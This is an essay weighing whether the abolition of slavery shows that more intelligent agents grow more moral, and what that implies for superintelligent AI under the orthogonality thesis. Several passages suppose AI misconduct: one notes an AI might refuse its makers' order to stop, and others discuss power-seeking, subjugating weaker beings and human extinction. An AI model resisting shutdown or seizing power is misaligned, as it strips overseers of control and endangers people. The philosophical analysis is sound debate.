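# Does the abolition of slavery show that more capable agents become more moral?

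## Slavery, its abolition and the argument built on them

Slavery was legal in most large societies for most of recorded history. Between the late eighteenth century and the late twentieth, governments everywhere outlawed it, and few people now defend it in public. Philosophers often cite abolition, the legal ending of slavery or of the slave trade, as a clear case of moral progress.

Writers also cite abolition in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that people turned against slavery because they knew more and reasoned better, and that a machine far more intelligent than any human would probably be kind for the same reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, credits education with improving people's goals as well as their abilities. Others think abolition was a historical accident, resulted from economic interest and resistance,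 or depended on traits of human nature. The forecast about machines depends on which explanation is right, since some of these causes might apply to a machine and others might not.

### Slavery before abolition

In chattel slavery, people are property that an owner can buy, sell and leave to heirs. Serfdom and debt bondage are other forms of unfree labour. A serf must live and work on someone else's land, and a person in debt bondage pledges labour as security for a loan, on terms that may never let the work pay it off. Laws against chattel slavery often left these other forms in place, so the date a country abolished slavery is a poor guide to when unfree labour ended there.

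The historian Seymour Drescher notes in *Abolition* that slavery existed throughout the world for thousands of years before the mid-fifteenth century, and that it thrived in the economically and culturally developed regions. *Slavery* (2015), a survey chapter from Cambridge University Press, likewise reports that most advanced states held slaves, as did some simpler societies, and that slavery went together with cities, trade and empires. European colonisation of the Americas then turned enslavement into an industry. Jean Allain's *Slavery Convention*, an introduction to the treaty of that name, gives an estimate that traders took 12.5 million people by force from Africa between 1501 and 1866, most of them for sugar plantations.

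Objections to slavery were old too. European jurists, following Roman law, held that slavery was contrary to nature but lawful under the law common to all nations. Jean Bodin in the sixteenth century and Montesquieu in the eighteenth attacked its moral basis, but on Allain's account the legal consensus outlasted their criticism. Educated Europeans therefore had access to arguments against slavery for a long time while their governments protected it.

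### How it ended

The main legal steps came in this order:

- 1772: In Somerset's case, the English judge Lord Mansfield ruled that an owner could not forcibly take James Somerset, an enslaved man, out of England to be sold. The ruling did not touch slavery in the colonies.
- 1791 to 1804: Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their owners. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, but the rebels defeated the French army and founded independent Haiti.
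- 1807: The British Parliament banned the slave trade. Slavery itself continued in the colonies.
- 1833: Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. It paid the owners £20 million in compensation and bound most of the freed people to several more years of unpaid work.
- 1865: After the Civil War, the United States abolished slavery by constitutional amendment, except as a punishment for crime.
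- 1888: Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.
- 1926: The Slavery Convention, a treaty of the League of Nations, committed its parties to end slavery "progressively and as soon as possible". It defined slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership".
- 1948: Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibited slavery and the slave trade in all their forms.
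- 1962: Saudi Arabia abolished slavery.
- 1981: Mauritania became the last country to do so. It made owning a slave a crime only in 2007.

Outlawing slavery did not end it in practice. Present-day counts of people in "modern slavery", which include forced labour and sometimes forced marriage, run to tens of millions. The means of abolition also varied, from a judge's ruling to an uprising to a civil war, so an explanation that fits the British vote of 1833 may not fit Haiti. Historians still dispute why Britain, which had carried more enslaved Africans than any other country in the eighteenth century, acted when it did.

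The societies that abolished slavery influenced one another heavily, so dozens of abolitions are much weaker evidence than they would be if each society had decided independently. After Britain left the slave trade, it pressed other states into treaties that let its navy search their ships, and Allain credits these treaties with effectively ending the Atlantic trade. A proposal in the early 1920s would have placed independent Ethiopia under League of Nations supervision because it had failed to suppress the slave trade.

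### The argument in four steps

The inference from abolition to machines runs as follows:

1. Moral concern widened. The moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society counts for their own sake, came to include people whom earlier generations had treated as property.
2. Growing capability caused the widening.
3. The same cause works in any agent that reasons, human or not.
4. So an agent far more capable than people will probably treat weaker beings well.

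Steps 1 and 2 are claims about history. Step 3 is a claim about minds in general. People who accept it often have in mind moral convergence, the idea that agents with different starting values come to share moral values as they reason better. Step 4 is a forecast about superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

People who see abolition as a historical accident dispute step 2. They think it depended on events that could easily have gone otherwise, so a society with the same wealth and learning might have kept its slaves. Explaining abolition by economic interest and resistance also casts doubt on step 2, because the causes are then profit, revolt and war rather than better reasoning. It casts doubt on step 1 too, since owners who give up slaves because slavery is no longer profitable, or because the slaves have defeated them in battle, need not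 care about those people any more than before.

Those who trace abolition to human nature can accept the first two steps, but they reject step 3. Reasoning may have widened concern only by acting on feelings that humans already had, such as sympathy. If so, a reasoner without such feelings could follow every abolitionist argument and remain unmoved.

These rival readings remove one reason to believe step 4, but they don't show that it is false. A superintelligence might treat people well simply because its makers trained it to, regardless of what ended slavery. Step 4 also extrapolates from the historical record in a way the first three steps do not, because enslaved people could plead, testify and revolt, while the weaker beings in the forecast might have no such means of influencing how they are treated.

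### What "capable" means

Capability is an agent's ability to reason, know things and achieve its goals. In arguments about abolition, the word can refer to a person's intelligence, a person's education, or a society's wealth and technology. A high level of one doesn't guarantee a high level of the others. For example, a brilliant person may have had no schooling, and most people in a rich country may have only average reasoning ability.

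One version of the argument is that Britain in 1833 was far more capable than ancient Athens and abolished slavery, which Athens kept, so a superintelligence, being far more capable than Britain, would probably be more moral still. This argument uses "capable" in two senses. Britain surpassed Athens in steam engines, printing presses and national income, while a superintelligence would surpass Britain in the reasoning power of a single mind. If "capable" means reasoning power throughout, it is doubtful that Britain was more capable than Athens. Aristotle defended slavery as natural, according to the encyclopedia entry *Slavery, World*, and it would be hard to argue that he reasoned less well than the typical member of the Parliament that passed the act of 1833.

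The argument can avoid sliding between meanings by keeping to one, but each raises a problem. If the meaning is wealth and technology, the long record before 1770 counts against step 2, because slavery thrived in the richer and more developed regions. If the meaning is education, the historical claim is more plausible, but schooling passes on values along with knowledge. A pupil who leaves school opposed to slavery may have reasoned her way to that view or absorbed it from her teachers, and only the first would be much evidence about reasoning itself.

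Writers on AI usually define intelligence more narrowly. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That definition doesn't specify which ends an agent has, and his best-known claim about AI depends on it.

### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He reasons that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. An AI could in principle be excellent at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be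 stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In this weak form, the thesis says only that such minds could exist. People often mistake it for the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds that developers will actually build. In terms of probability, this stronger claim is that P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal), so you learn nothing about what an AI wants from knowing how intelligent it is. The weak form does not imply this. Similarly, adults of almost any height can have almost any weight within wide limits, but tall people are still heavier on average.

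Papers that move from a claim about what is possible to one about what is likely are easy to find. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, then infers that, if this is correct, we should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with our values. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, uses the thesis to directly refute the idea that superintelligent machines will be benevolent because humans grew nicer as they advanced. The thesis does refute the idea that they *must* be benevolent, but because it is only about what is possible, it cannot settle step 4, which is that they probably will be.

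*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies a further claim between the two, that there is a substantial enough chance of an unfriendly AI to justify caution. This claim needs its own evidence about how developers build these systems. The essay also reports two polls on what the orthogonality thesis means. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the wording affects how people answer.

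(The labels vary between authors. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call the thesis "weak" if a given pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in some environment and "strong" if it is compatible in any. Theirs is a different distinction from the one between possibility and practice.)

Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist and rejects only the practical claim. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, disputes the weak form too. He argues that an agent that judged every step by one fixed goal would have more possible courses of action to compare than any physical computer could handle, so he thinks it astronomically unlikely that a paperclip maximiser could become the all-powerful planner of the thought experiment. He argues that language models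 avoid this problem because they learn to predict human writing and so absorb human values along with human knowledge; a model that completes a sentence about killing innocent people will almost always condemn the killing. If he is right, the material these systems learn from gives us a reason to expect decent behaviour from them, but their capability as such does not. Heylighen also grants that heavy pressure to maximise a single measure would push a system to exploit loopholes, whatever it had learned from text.

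The weak form is enough for some purposes. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from the premise that high intelligence guarantees no particular final goal. It concludes that if most possible goals favour seeking power, nobody should be *extremely* confident before deployment that a very capable agent will not seek it.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended or from what is good for people. If becoming more capable improves an agent's goals, a superintelligence that started out misaligned might come to spare, and even protect, most of what people value. Otherwise, greater capability would only make it better at pursuing its original goals, to the detriment of everything those goals leave out.

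### Moral realism

Some people accept step 3 because they think there are moral truths that a good reasoner can find. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), all realist accounts hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, but only some accounts add independence from human thought. That addition matters here because if morality depended on human wants, a machine with other wants would have no obvious reason to care about it. If realism in this fuller sense is correct, "slavery is wrong" was as true in Aristotle's Athens as it is now, and abolition can count as the late acceptance of a discovery.

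Moral realism alone does not establish step 4. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truth, and that knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk from AI without removing it. The Roman jurists who held that slavery was contrary to nature but still lawful give a slight reason to doubt that moral knowledge compels action, though "contrary to nature" was a weaker charge in Roman law than "wrong".

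Bostrom thinks the weak orthogonality thesis could hold even if all fully rational agents knew the moral truth and obeyed it, because an AI might plan flawlessly and be just as powerful without whatever else full rationality requires. The consequences of obeying the moral truth also depend on what that truth is. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's later work in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reason to convert human bodies, along with all other matter, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

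## The case that better reasoning widens moral concern

Step 2 of the argument is that growing capability caused moral concern to widen. The philosophers who defend this step mostly take capability to mean the ability to reason, exercised by many people arguing with each other over generations. Their central idea is that anyone who gives a reason for treating some people well, and applies it consistently, will find that it also covers people she had left out.

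### Reasons that a whole group can accept

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) begins with animals that live in groups. Our ancestors tended to help their relatives and return favours long before they could reason. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without having to explain the difference. Once creatures can talk, they need an answer when others ask, "Why did you do that?"

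Singer gives the example of a woman who takes nuts that another member of her tribe gathered, but lets nobody take hers. If she defends this by saying that it benefits her, the others have no reason to accept it. She needs a reason that doesn't mention her in particular, such as that skilled warriors deserve a larger share. She may have picked that reason only because she is a skilled warrior, but it commits her to giving equally skilled warriors as many nuts as she gets, and to taking fewer once her skill declines. Singer thinks that even a pretence of impartiality lets ethical argument begin, since other people can hold her to what she said.

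For a long time people settled most such disputes by custom. Customs are impartial between individuals, at least in form, though they can oppress whole groups such as women or the poor. Singer thinks people began to question custom when they learned that other societies lived differently, as the Greeks had by the time of Socrates. He concedes that the timing of such questioning is accidental but denies that the long-run direction is.

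Singer argues that if ethical decisions must rest on reasons everyone can accept, they must give equal weight to the interests of everyone they affect. He tests this principle against rivals, such as the principle that everyone should pursue their own interests. Someone might defend that rival by saying, as some economists do, that selfishness makes everyone better off, but then the underlying aim is still the good of all. If she says instead that selfishness is simply right, she may be expressing a personal preference, which deserves no more weight than anyone else's. She may also be claiming a moral truth that holds regardless of what anyone wants, but in 1981 Singer found such truths too mysterious to accept. His case for step 2 therefore did not need moral realism, although he wrote in the preface to the 2011 edition that he had become more open to it.

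### Past the edge of the group

So far the argument supports moral concern only for members of the group. Singer quotes the biblical law that let Israelites buy foreigners as permanent slaves but forbade them to treat fellow Israelites that way. Every Israelite could accept that code, and nobody had to justify it to the Canaanites, who could not. Singer himself raises the objection that a group often gains by ignoring outsiders, so the need to justify yourself to its members should make you favour the group.

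He answers that beginning to reason is like stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight, because you cannot know beforehand where you will end up. The people who first kept count by cutting notches in sticks did not know that the logic of numbers led to square roots and calculus. According to one story, Thomas Hobbes read one of Euclid's theorems and swore it was impossible, then traced the proof back step by step until he had to accept it.

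In ethics the corresponding step is short. A woman who has granted that her interests don't matter more than her neighbour's just because they are hers will start to wonder why her society's interests should matter more than another society's just because it is hers. She has already given up "it benefits me" as a justification, and "it benefits us" has the same form. Singer thinks people, so far as they reason, will not put up with that conflict in their beliefs.

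One of Singer's historical examples is the law on foreigners' inheritance. In many parts of Europe, the authorities used to confiscate a foreigner's property when he died. The French National Assembly abolished this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave French people the same right, and France dropped that limit in 1819. England did not give foreigners equal inheritance rights until 1870. The example fits Singer's account, though trading nations also had a commercial reason to protect foreigners' property.

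The argument is weakest where it extends moral concern beyond the group. You can believe without contradiction that everyone should put their own society first, just as Singer allows that everyone has special duties to their own kin, because that principle doesn't mention any particular person or society. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2023) explains the inconsistency better. He agrees that it isn't illogical to limit moral concern to your own group. But people usually think that members of their group matter because of something about them, such as their ability to suffer, to reason or to run their own lives, and outsiders have these features to the same degree. So a consistency argument only works on someone who already accepts a general reason for respecting people.

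### Pinker and Huemer on the long trend

The psychologist Steven Pinker took up Singer's escalator in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of the decline of violence. Pinker's stages, as Sauer lists them, run from the pacification of early societies through a "humanitarian revolution" to the recent rights revolutions. Pinker places the abolition of slavery in the humanitarian revolution, alongside the end of judicial torture. Much like Singer, he argues that if I want you to get off my foot, I can't expect you to listen while I claim a right to stand on yours. He says the argument assumes that the reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and can understand what they say.

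Pinker attributes the timing to the earlier spread of printing and literacy, which exposed more people to unfamiliar arguments and, through fiction, unfamiliar lives. He suggests that rising intelligence also helped later, a claim that depends on studies of intelligence and attitudes.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) makes the bolder claim that liberal values spread because they are true. He defines liberalism as recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He cites changes in many areas of life. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country outlawed slavery, most governments gave up torture, and women won the vote. The share of countries that are democracies by modern standards rose from zero in 1800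 to about half.

Huemer thinks these changes are too orderly to be chance, since they fit one ethical outlook and have gone in one direction for centuries in nearly every society. Natural selection works too slowly to explain them, and there is no sign that American racists began having fewer children in the 1960s. If slavery declined because it suited farming better than industry, some other cause must have made women's suffrage popular in the same period, and yet another must have discredited torture. Huemer finds that much coincidence hard to believe. He compares ethics to science, where early societies disagreed about how the Earth formed and astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree. He argues that we should expect views to converge wherever there is a truth and people have some way of finding it, however unreliable.

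Huemer argues that people find moral truth in small steps. At any time, he thinks, a few people are somewhat less biased than their contemporaries, and they push for values a little better than the prevailing ones. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once his readers had accepted that much, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential positions.

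He thinks the injustice of slavery can explain its abolition in the same way, through people's moral beliefs. He argues that these beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, so people would probably come to see slavery as the serious injustice it is. Because people also tend to abolish practices they generally regard as seriously unjust, abolition was probable.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Sauer objects that humans have long been able to reason, and that influential people argued against bias long before the liberal reforms, so reasoning doesn't explain why the reforms came when they did. He prefers an explanation from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which the medieval church's marriage rules broke up Europe's extended kin networks, and people who grew up without those networks came to think more analytically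 and cooperate more with strangers. Henrich's explanation doesn't rely on moral facts, so it counts against Huemer's realism. It is a weaker objection to step 2, because analytic thinking is part of the explanation.

The worldwide agreement on slavery is also weaker evidence than agreement in astronomy. An astronomer in Egypt can check a French measurement independently, whereas some governments acted against the slave trade only under British pressure. Although Huemer describes the liberal trend as millennia old, slavery in the Americas was growing into an industry while Locke was writing about toleration. Locke himself had invested in the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic. It is also unclear whether influence favours reformers. Huemer points out, in arguing against the idea that security makes people liberal, that aristocrats were the most secure people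 of the past and were usually the oppressors.

### What the abolitionists argued

If step 2 is right, abolitionists should have won people over partly by reasoning with them. Their writings contain arguments of the kind Singer and Sauer describe, and each starts from something the audience already claimed to believe.

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They argued that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or colour they are". They reminded their readers how much people at sea feared that a strange ship might carry Turks who would capture them and sell them into slavery. The regional meeting declined to rule on the protest, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. A sound argument from the Golden Rule, which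 no Quaker could openly reject, took 88 years to prevail in an unusually conscientious community. This suggests that appeals to consistency change minds slowly or that something else had to change first.

Two Africans who had survived slavery made the Christian case against it to British readers. Slave traders kidnapped Ottobah Cugoano as a boy in what is now Ghana and took him to Grenada. In *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery* (1787), he argued that no one could keep slaves and obey the law of God. Some of his opponents claimed that Noah's curse on Canaan had condemned Africans to servitude, and he replied that Africans were not Canaan's descendants. Olaudah Equiano's *Interesting Narrative* (1789) describes a sale at which buyers separated brothers who would never see each other again. Equiano then addresses his readers as "nominal Christians" and asks whether they learned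 this from a God who told them to do as they would be done by. Both men relied on the Golden Rule and on the belief, shared by most British Christians, that all people descend from Adam and Eve.

On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, spoke in Rochester, New York, to an audience celebrating the Declaration of Independence. He asked whether its principles of freedom and justice extended to him. He declined to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders had already conceded it in their laws. He said that Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a black man could hang and only two for which a white man could, and that nobody wrote such laws for animals. His listeners already believed that all men had a right to liberty, so he only needed them to admit that "men" included him.

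### Other ways to be consistent

Someone who notices a conflict among his beliefs can remove it by changing any of them. A slave owner who believed in equal rights could free his slaves, or he could decide that they were not his equals. Alexander Stephens, vice president of the Confederacy, did the latter in an 1861 speech. He granted that the abolitionists' conclusions would be "logical and just" if the races were equal, but he rejected that premise.

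Others, such as the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh, gave up the general principle. In 1854 he denied that people are born with equal rights, writing that some were born "with saddles on their backs" and others "booted and spurred to ride them". He thought slavery was right in principle for white workers too. Neither Fitzhugh nor Stephens had an inconsistency left to correct.

People who think reasoning leads to moral truth can reply that Stephens's view rested on a false belief about human beings, and that inquiry removes false beliefs. Singer quotes at length from *An American Dilemma* (1944), the economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race relations in the United States. Myrdal thought white Americans used false beliefs to reconcile discrimination with the general principles they professed, and that science, education and public discussion made this increasingly difficult. Sauer likewise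 counts the debunking of supposed group differences among the causes of moral progress.

The reply shows that Stephens's position was unstable in the long run, but it cannot explain abolition, because the science changed too late. Stephens compared his view of race to Galileo's discoveries and expected the world to accept it in time. He had some reason for confidence, because the physician Samuel Morton had ranked the races by skull size, and Louis Agassiz, a famous naturalist at Harvard, taught that they had separate origins. Scientists did not broadly reject racial ranking until the twentieth century, generations after Britain and the United States had abolished slavery. Their findings may have helped to stop slavery from regaining respectable defenders.

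Everyday evidence was available much sooner. Anyone who read Equiano or heard Douglass could tell that a former slave might reason better than most of his audience. But people are often slow to notice evidence against a false belief when their income depends on it.

Correcting factual errors also does nothing to change a view that doesn't rest on them. The biblical law let Israelites enslave foreigners for being foreigners, whatever their abilities, and Fitzhugh did not need Africans to be inferior in order to defend slavery. From the other side, Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that a people's degree of talent was no measure of their rights, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the lord of anyone else. For a reader who agreed with that, Stephens's claim about race would have been irrelevant even if it were true. (Jefferson owned more than 600 people over his lifetime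 and freed very few of them, which bears on whether seeing the force of a reason is enough to make anyone act on it.)

The realist's reply therefore applies to people who accept a general principle, exclude others from it on factual grounds, and will change their minds when the facts prove them wrong. Many people in Britain and the northern United States fitted that description. The reply gives no reason to think that reasoning would lead someone who didn't already hold the general principle to accept it.

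### Sympathy in place of argument

The philosopher Richard Rorty thought abstract argument had contributed very little to widening moral concern. His 1993 lecture *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* began with reports from the war in Bosnia of Serbs torturing and killing Muslim prisoners. The killers did not see themselves as violating human rights, because they did not think of Muslims as human. They could have accepted every principle about what we owe to human beings and still continued the killing.

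Fernandes's *Richard Rorty On Rights* summarises Rorty's lecture in three claims: we cannot justify human rights, reason is useless for promoting them, and we should concentrate on "sentimental education" instead. By this Rorty meant telling stories that lead people to feel for strangers, and so to see more and more of them as "people like us". According to Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel*, he came to see novels as an important way to do this, because they can make readers notice suffering they would otherwise overlook.

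The history of abolition partly supports him. Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), in which a mother flees across a frozen river to stop a trader from taking her son, sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. Douglass was skilled in argument, but he told his Rochester audience that the time called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument". He thought they already agreed with the premises and needed to feel something about them.

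But people can tell stories in defence of slavery too. Southern novelists answered Stowe with tales of kind masters and contented slaves, such as Mary Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin*, published the same year as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. A reader of both novels needs evidence and reasoning to work out which one describes slavery truthfully. Sympathy also tends to favour people whose stories we have heard, while a law against slavery protects everyone. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009) concludes that sentimental education is inadequate for addressing present-day human rights problems, but recommends keeping Rorty's emphasis on sentiment as part of a broader approach.

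The abolitionists' writings can't show whether reason or sympathy did more to turn readers against slavery. Equiano put his appeal to the Golden Rule directly after his description of brothers being sold separately, and a reader persuaded by the book might not have known which of the two had changed her mind. Each may also have depended on the other. Stories may have made people willing to count the enslaved as human, and argument may have led them to apply to everyone what they felt for a few.

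How much each contributed matters a great deal for forecasts about other minds. Singer expects the standards of "rational, social beings" to tend towards impartiality even in a remote galaxy, though he allows that the obstacles there might be much stronger or weaker. His claim covers only beings who have to justify themselves to one another, and only the morality they would choose as a group. He treats what an individual has reason to do as a separate question. Within those limits, better reasoning should lead to wider concern in any species.

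Rorty's account does not support any such general expectation. Sentimental education needs listeners who are safe and can feel for others. *The Role of Sentiment in Grounding Human Rights* quotes Rorty as saying that it "only works on people who can relax long enough to listen". A brilliant reasoner without sympathy might understand *Uncle Tom's Cabin* perfectly and predict which chapters would make readers cry without caring what happened to Tom.

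## The case carried over to artificial minds

Several writers expect of machines roughly what Singer expected of reasoning beings in a remote galaxy. They disagree about what would make the machines good, so their arguments are open to different objections.

### Better because smarter

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall compares people today with their ancestors of 40,000 years ago. People then lived in tribes of a few hundred that fought each other almost constantly, and they now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents. Their genes have hardly changed in that time, so Hall credits their ideas for the change. He thinks ethics, like science, is a store of lessons that many people gathered over many generations. He concludes that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter.

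If human genes have hardly changed, "smarter" has to mean that people know more. But Hall also argues that criminals tend to have low IQs, which is a claim about differences between individuals. Even if that evidence were solid, it would have little bearing on slavery. A Virginia planter broke no law by owning people, so crime figures would not have included the harm he did to them.

The claim about knowledge carries over to machines more easily. Hall points out that AIs will consist entirely of human ideas, without our animal heritage. They could read all of moral philosophy, along with history, economics and game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice), and understand it better than we do. They could also copy memories from one another, and learn directly from experiences that people know only as rules handed down. However, human ideas include Fitzhugh's defence of slavery as well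 as Douglass's attack on it. Hall says that we can give AIs the best of ourselves if we are wise enough, so his optimism partly depends on the people who choose which ideas AIs are given.

### Rank, trade and long lives

Hall attributes the centuries-long stability of slavery to a human "pecking order". In a famine, a group that shared its food equally might all starve, whereas a group that fed its higher-ranking members first would survive. In his view, humans therefore evolved strong feelings about status, which can override conscience when someone in authority gives an order. He cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiments, in which ordinary people inflicted what they took to be painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Hall thinks designers could leave this mechanism out of AIs, since markets now allocate resources better than rank does.

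If he is right about that, the credit goes to the designers, since becoming more intelligent doesn't make an AI less deferential to rank. Deference also explains only part of slavery. It may help explain why free people tolerated the system, but owners controlled the enslaved with whips, patrols and armed force. A machine with enough of an advantage in force could subjugate others even if no one deferred to it. An AI without deference might refuse a tyrant's orders, but it might also refuse its makers' order to stop.

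Hall also argues that AIs would gain by trading with us, even if they were better than us at everything. Economists call this principle the law of comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets an hour, or four of a more complicated gadget, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight gadgets, and you give him 12 widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight gadgets, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make on your own. Joe's 12 widgets would have taken him 12 hours.

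The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than robbing him. If you could force Joe to hand over his gadgets and keep him alive on three widgets a day, you would be nine widgets better off than under the fair exchange. Slave owners made much the same calculation. Joe would be in even more danger if you could put a copy of yourself in his workshop, because the copy would make 64 widgets a day.

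Hall next argues that AIs need not die. People often plan only a few years ahead, whereas an AI could expect to live with the results of its actions indefinitely, so it would have more to gain from a reputation for honesty. It also could not count on dying before anyone discovered its crimes. This gives an AI a reason to behave well towards anyone who might find out and punish it. But people might be unable to punish a superintelligence, just as enslaved people could rarely punish their owners.

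Hall concedes much of this himself. He expects some AIs to pull so far ahead of the rest that they have little reason to return favours. He also says that any goal gives an agent some self-interest, because the agent will usually prefer to use a resource for its own purposes than leave it to someone with different ones. He predicts that corporate AIs will probably be aggressive and selfish and that military ones will have equally disturbing motives. He calls an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath", and in 2007 he thought it almost certain that someone would build one, probably within two decades. He adds that even the good AIs might refuse to deal with people if we turned out to be the least honest creatures around. He ultimately claims that AIs "stand a very good chance" of being morally better than we are.

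Hall also discusses whether people may own AIs. He thinks we might justify it in the short run by arguing that an AI would rather be a slave than never exist. Roman jurists similarly justified enslaving prisoners of war, whom their captors could have killed. Hall sees the parallel with human slavery and expects society to free AIs eventually, because free AIs could benefit it more.

### An argument from education

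In March 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson listed the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights among the results of education. He granted that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how. But he thought education had, on the whole, improved what people want as well as their ability to get it.

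He uses this to argue against the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. His argument has two premises:

1. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, then education and knowledge are not means of moral betterment.
2. Education and knowledge are means of moral betterment.

Aaronson concludes that intelligence and goals are related in practice. He adds that anyone who rejects this conclusion should want every being that doesn't share their values to be ignorant.

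The two premises are about different groups of minds. The evidence for the second comes entirely from humans, but the practical orthogonality thesis is about the minds that developers will build. The first premise is therefore true only if education does for those minds whatever it does for people. You can consistently believe that education improves people and doubt that it would improve a machine.

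The argument therefore requires only that education improve the AIs we are likely to get, not every possible mind. Aaronson has some reason to think it would. He says you could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next piece of text, both, or neither. If later systems also have several goals that can change, what they learn might affect those goals. He finds it strange to suppose that an AI could master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never use it to question its goal of making paperclips. He calls this possible but not "trivial". He also says he is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI with the pursuit of wisdom among its goals would not kill us for our iron; his claim doesn't cover an AI without that goal.

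Aaronson proposes replacing the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and he thinks the angle between intelligence and good goals is large but smaller than that, so the two tend somewhat to go together. He compares a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but mostly cares about heroin. Such people exist, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and good goals that far.

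How reassuring this is depends on the angle. In statistics, the correlation between two traits is the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees and about 0.17 at 80 degrees, where intelligence would account for only 3% of the variation in goals. At 60 degrees, it would account for 25%. Aaronson doesn't estimate the angle. A more capable agent can also do more harm if its goals are bad, so at 80 degrees a superintelligence might have slightly better goals than a person but still be far more dangerous.

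In the same essay, Aaronson also drew support from the scarcity of first-rate scientists among the Nazis, an example that Dung (2024) takes up in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and said it might be more likely to play a central part in saving humanity. By 2025 he had become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he responded to the book of the same name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He wrote that governments should be more cautious about AI, and that he didn't know whether goals were orthogonal to abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He still doubted the strong forms of the orthogonality thesis, and was about to debate it with Soares.

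### Empathy without moral truth

Soares also spoke at LessOnline with Scott Sumner, a macroeconomist best known for his writing on monetary policy. Sumner recorded another conversation there for the podcast Doom Debates, *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), whose topics included the orthogonality thesis and the Nazis as an outlier in history. The blogger Peter McCluskey replied to him in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025). McCluskey says Sumner sees a pattern of agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that AIs will continue it.

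By McCluskey's account, Sumner follows Rorty in thinking that moral claims can be true only in a sense that depends on a society and its history, and he doesn't rely on moral realism. This is a surprising starting point for an optimist about machines, because Rorty thought wider moral concern came from sympathy and owed very little to argument. To argue on Rorty's terms that a superintelligence would be kind, Sumner needs empathy to come with intelligence. He seems to believe it does, since he reportedly thinks psychopaths cannot empathise because their cognition lacks something.

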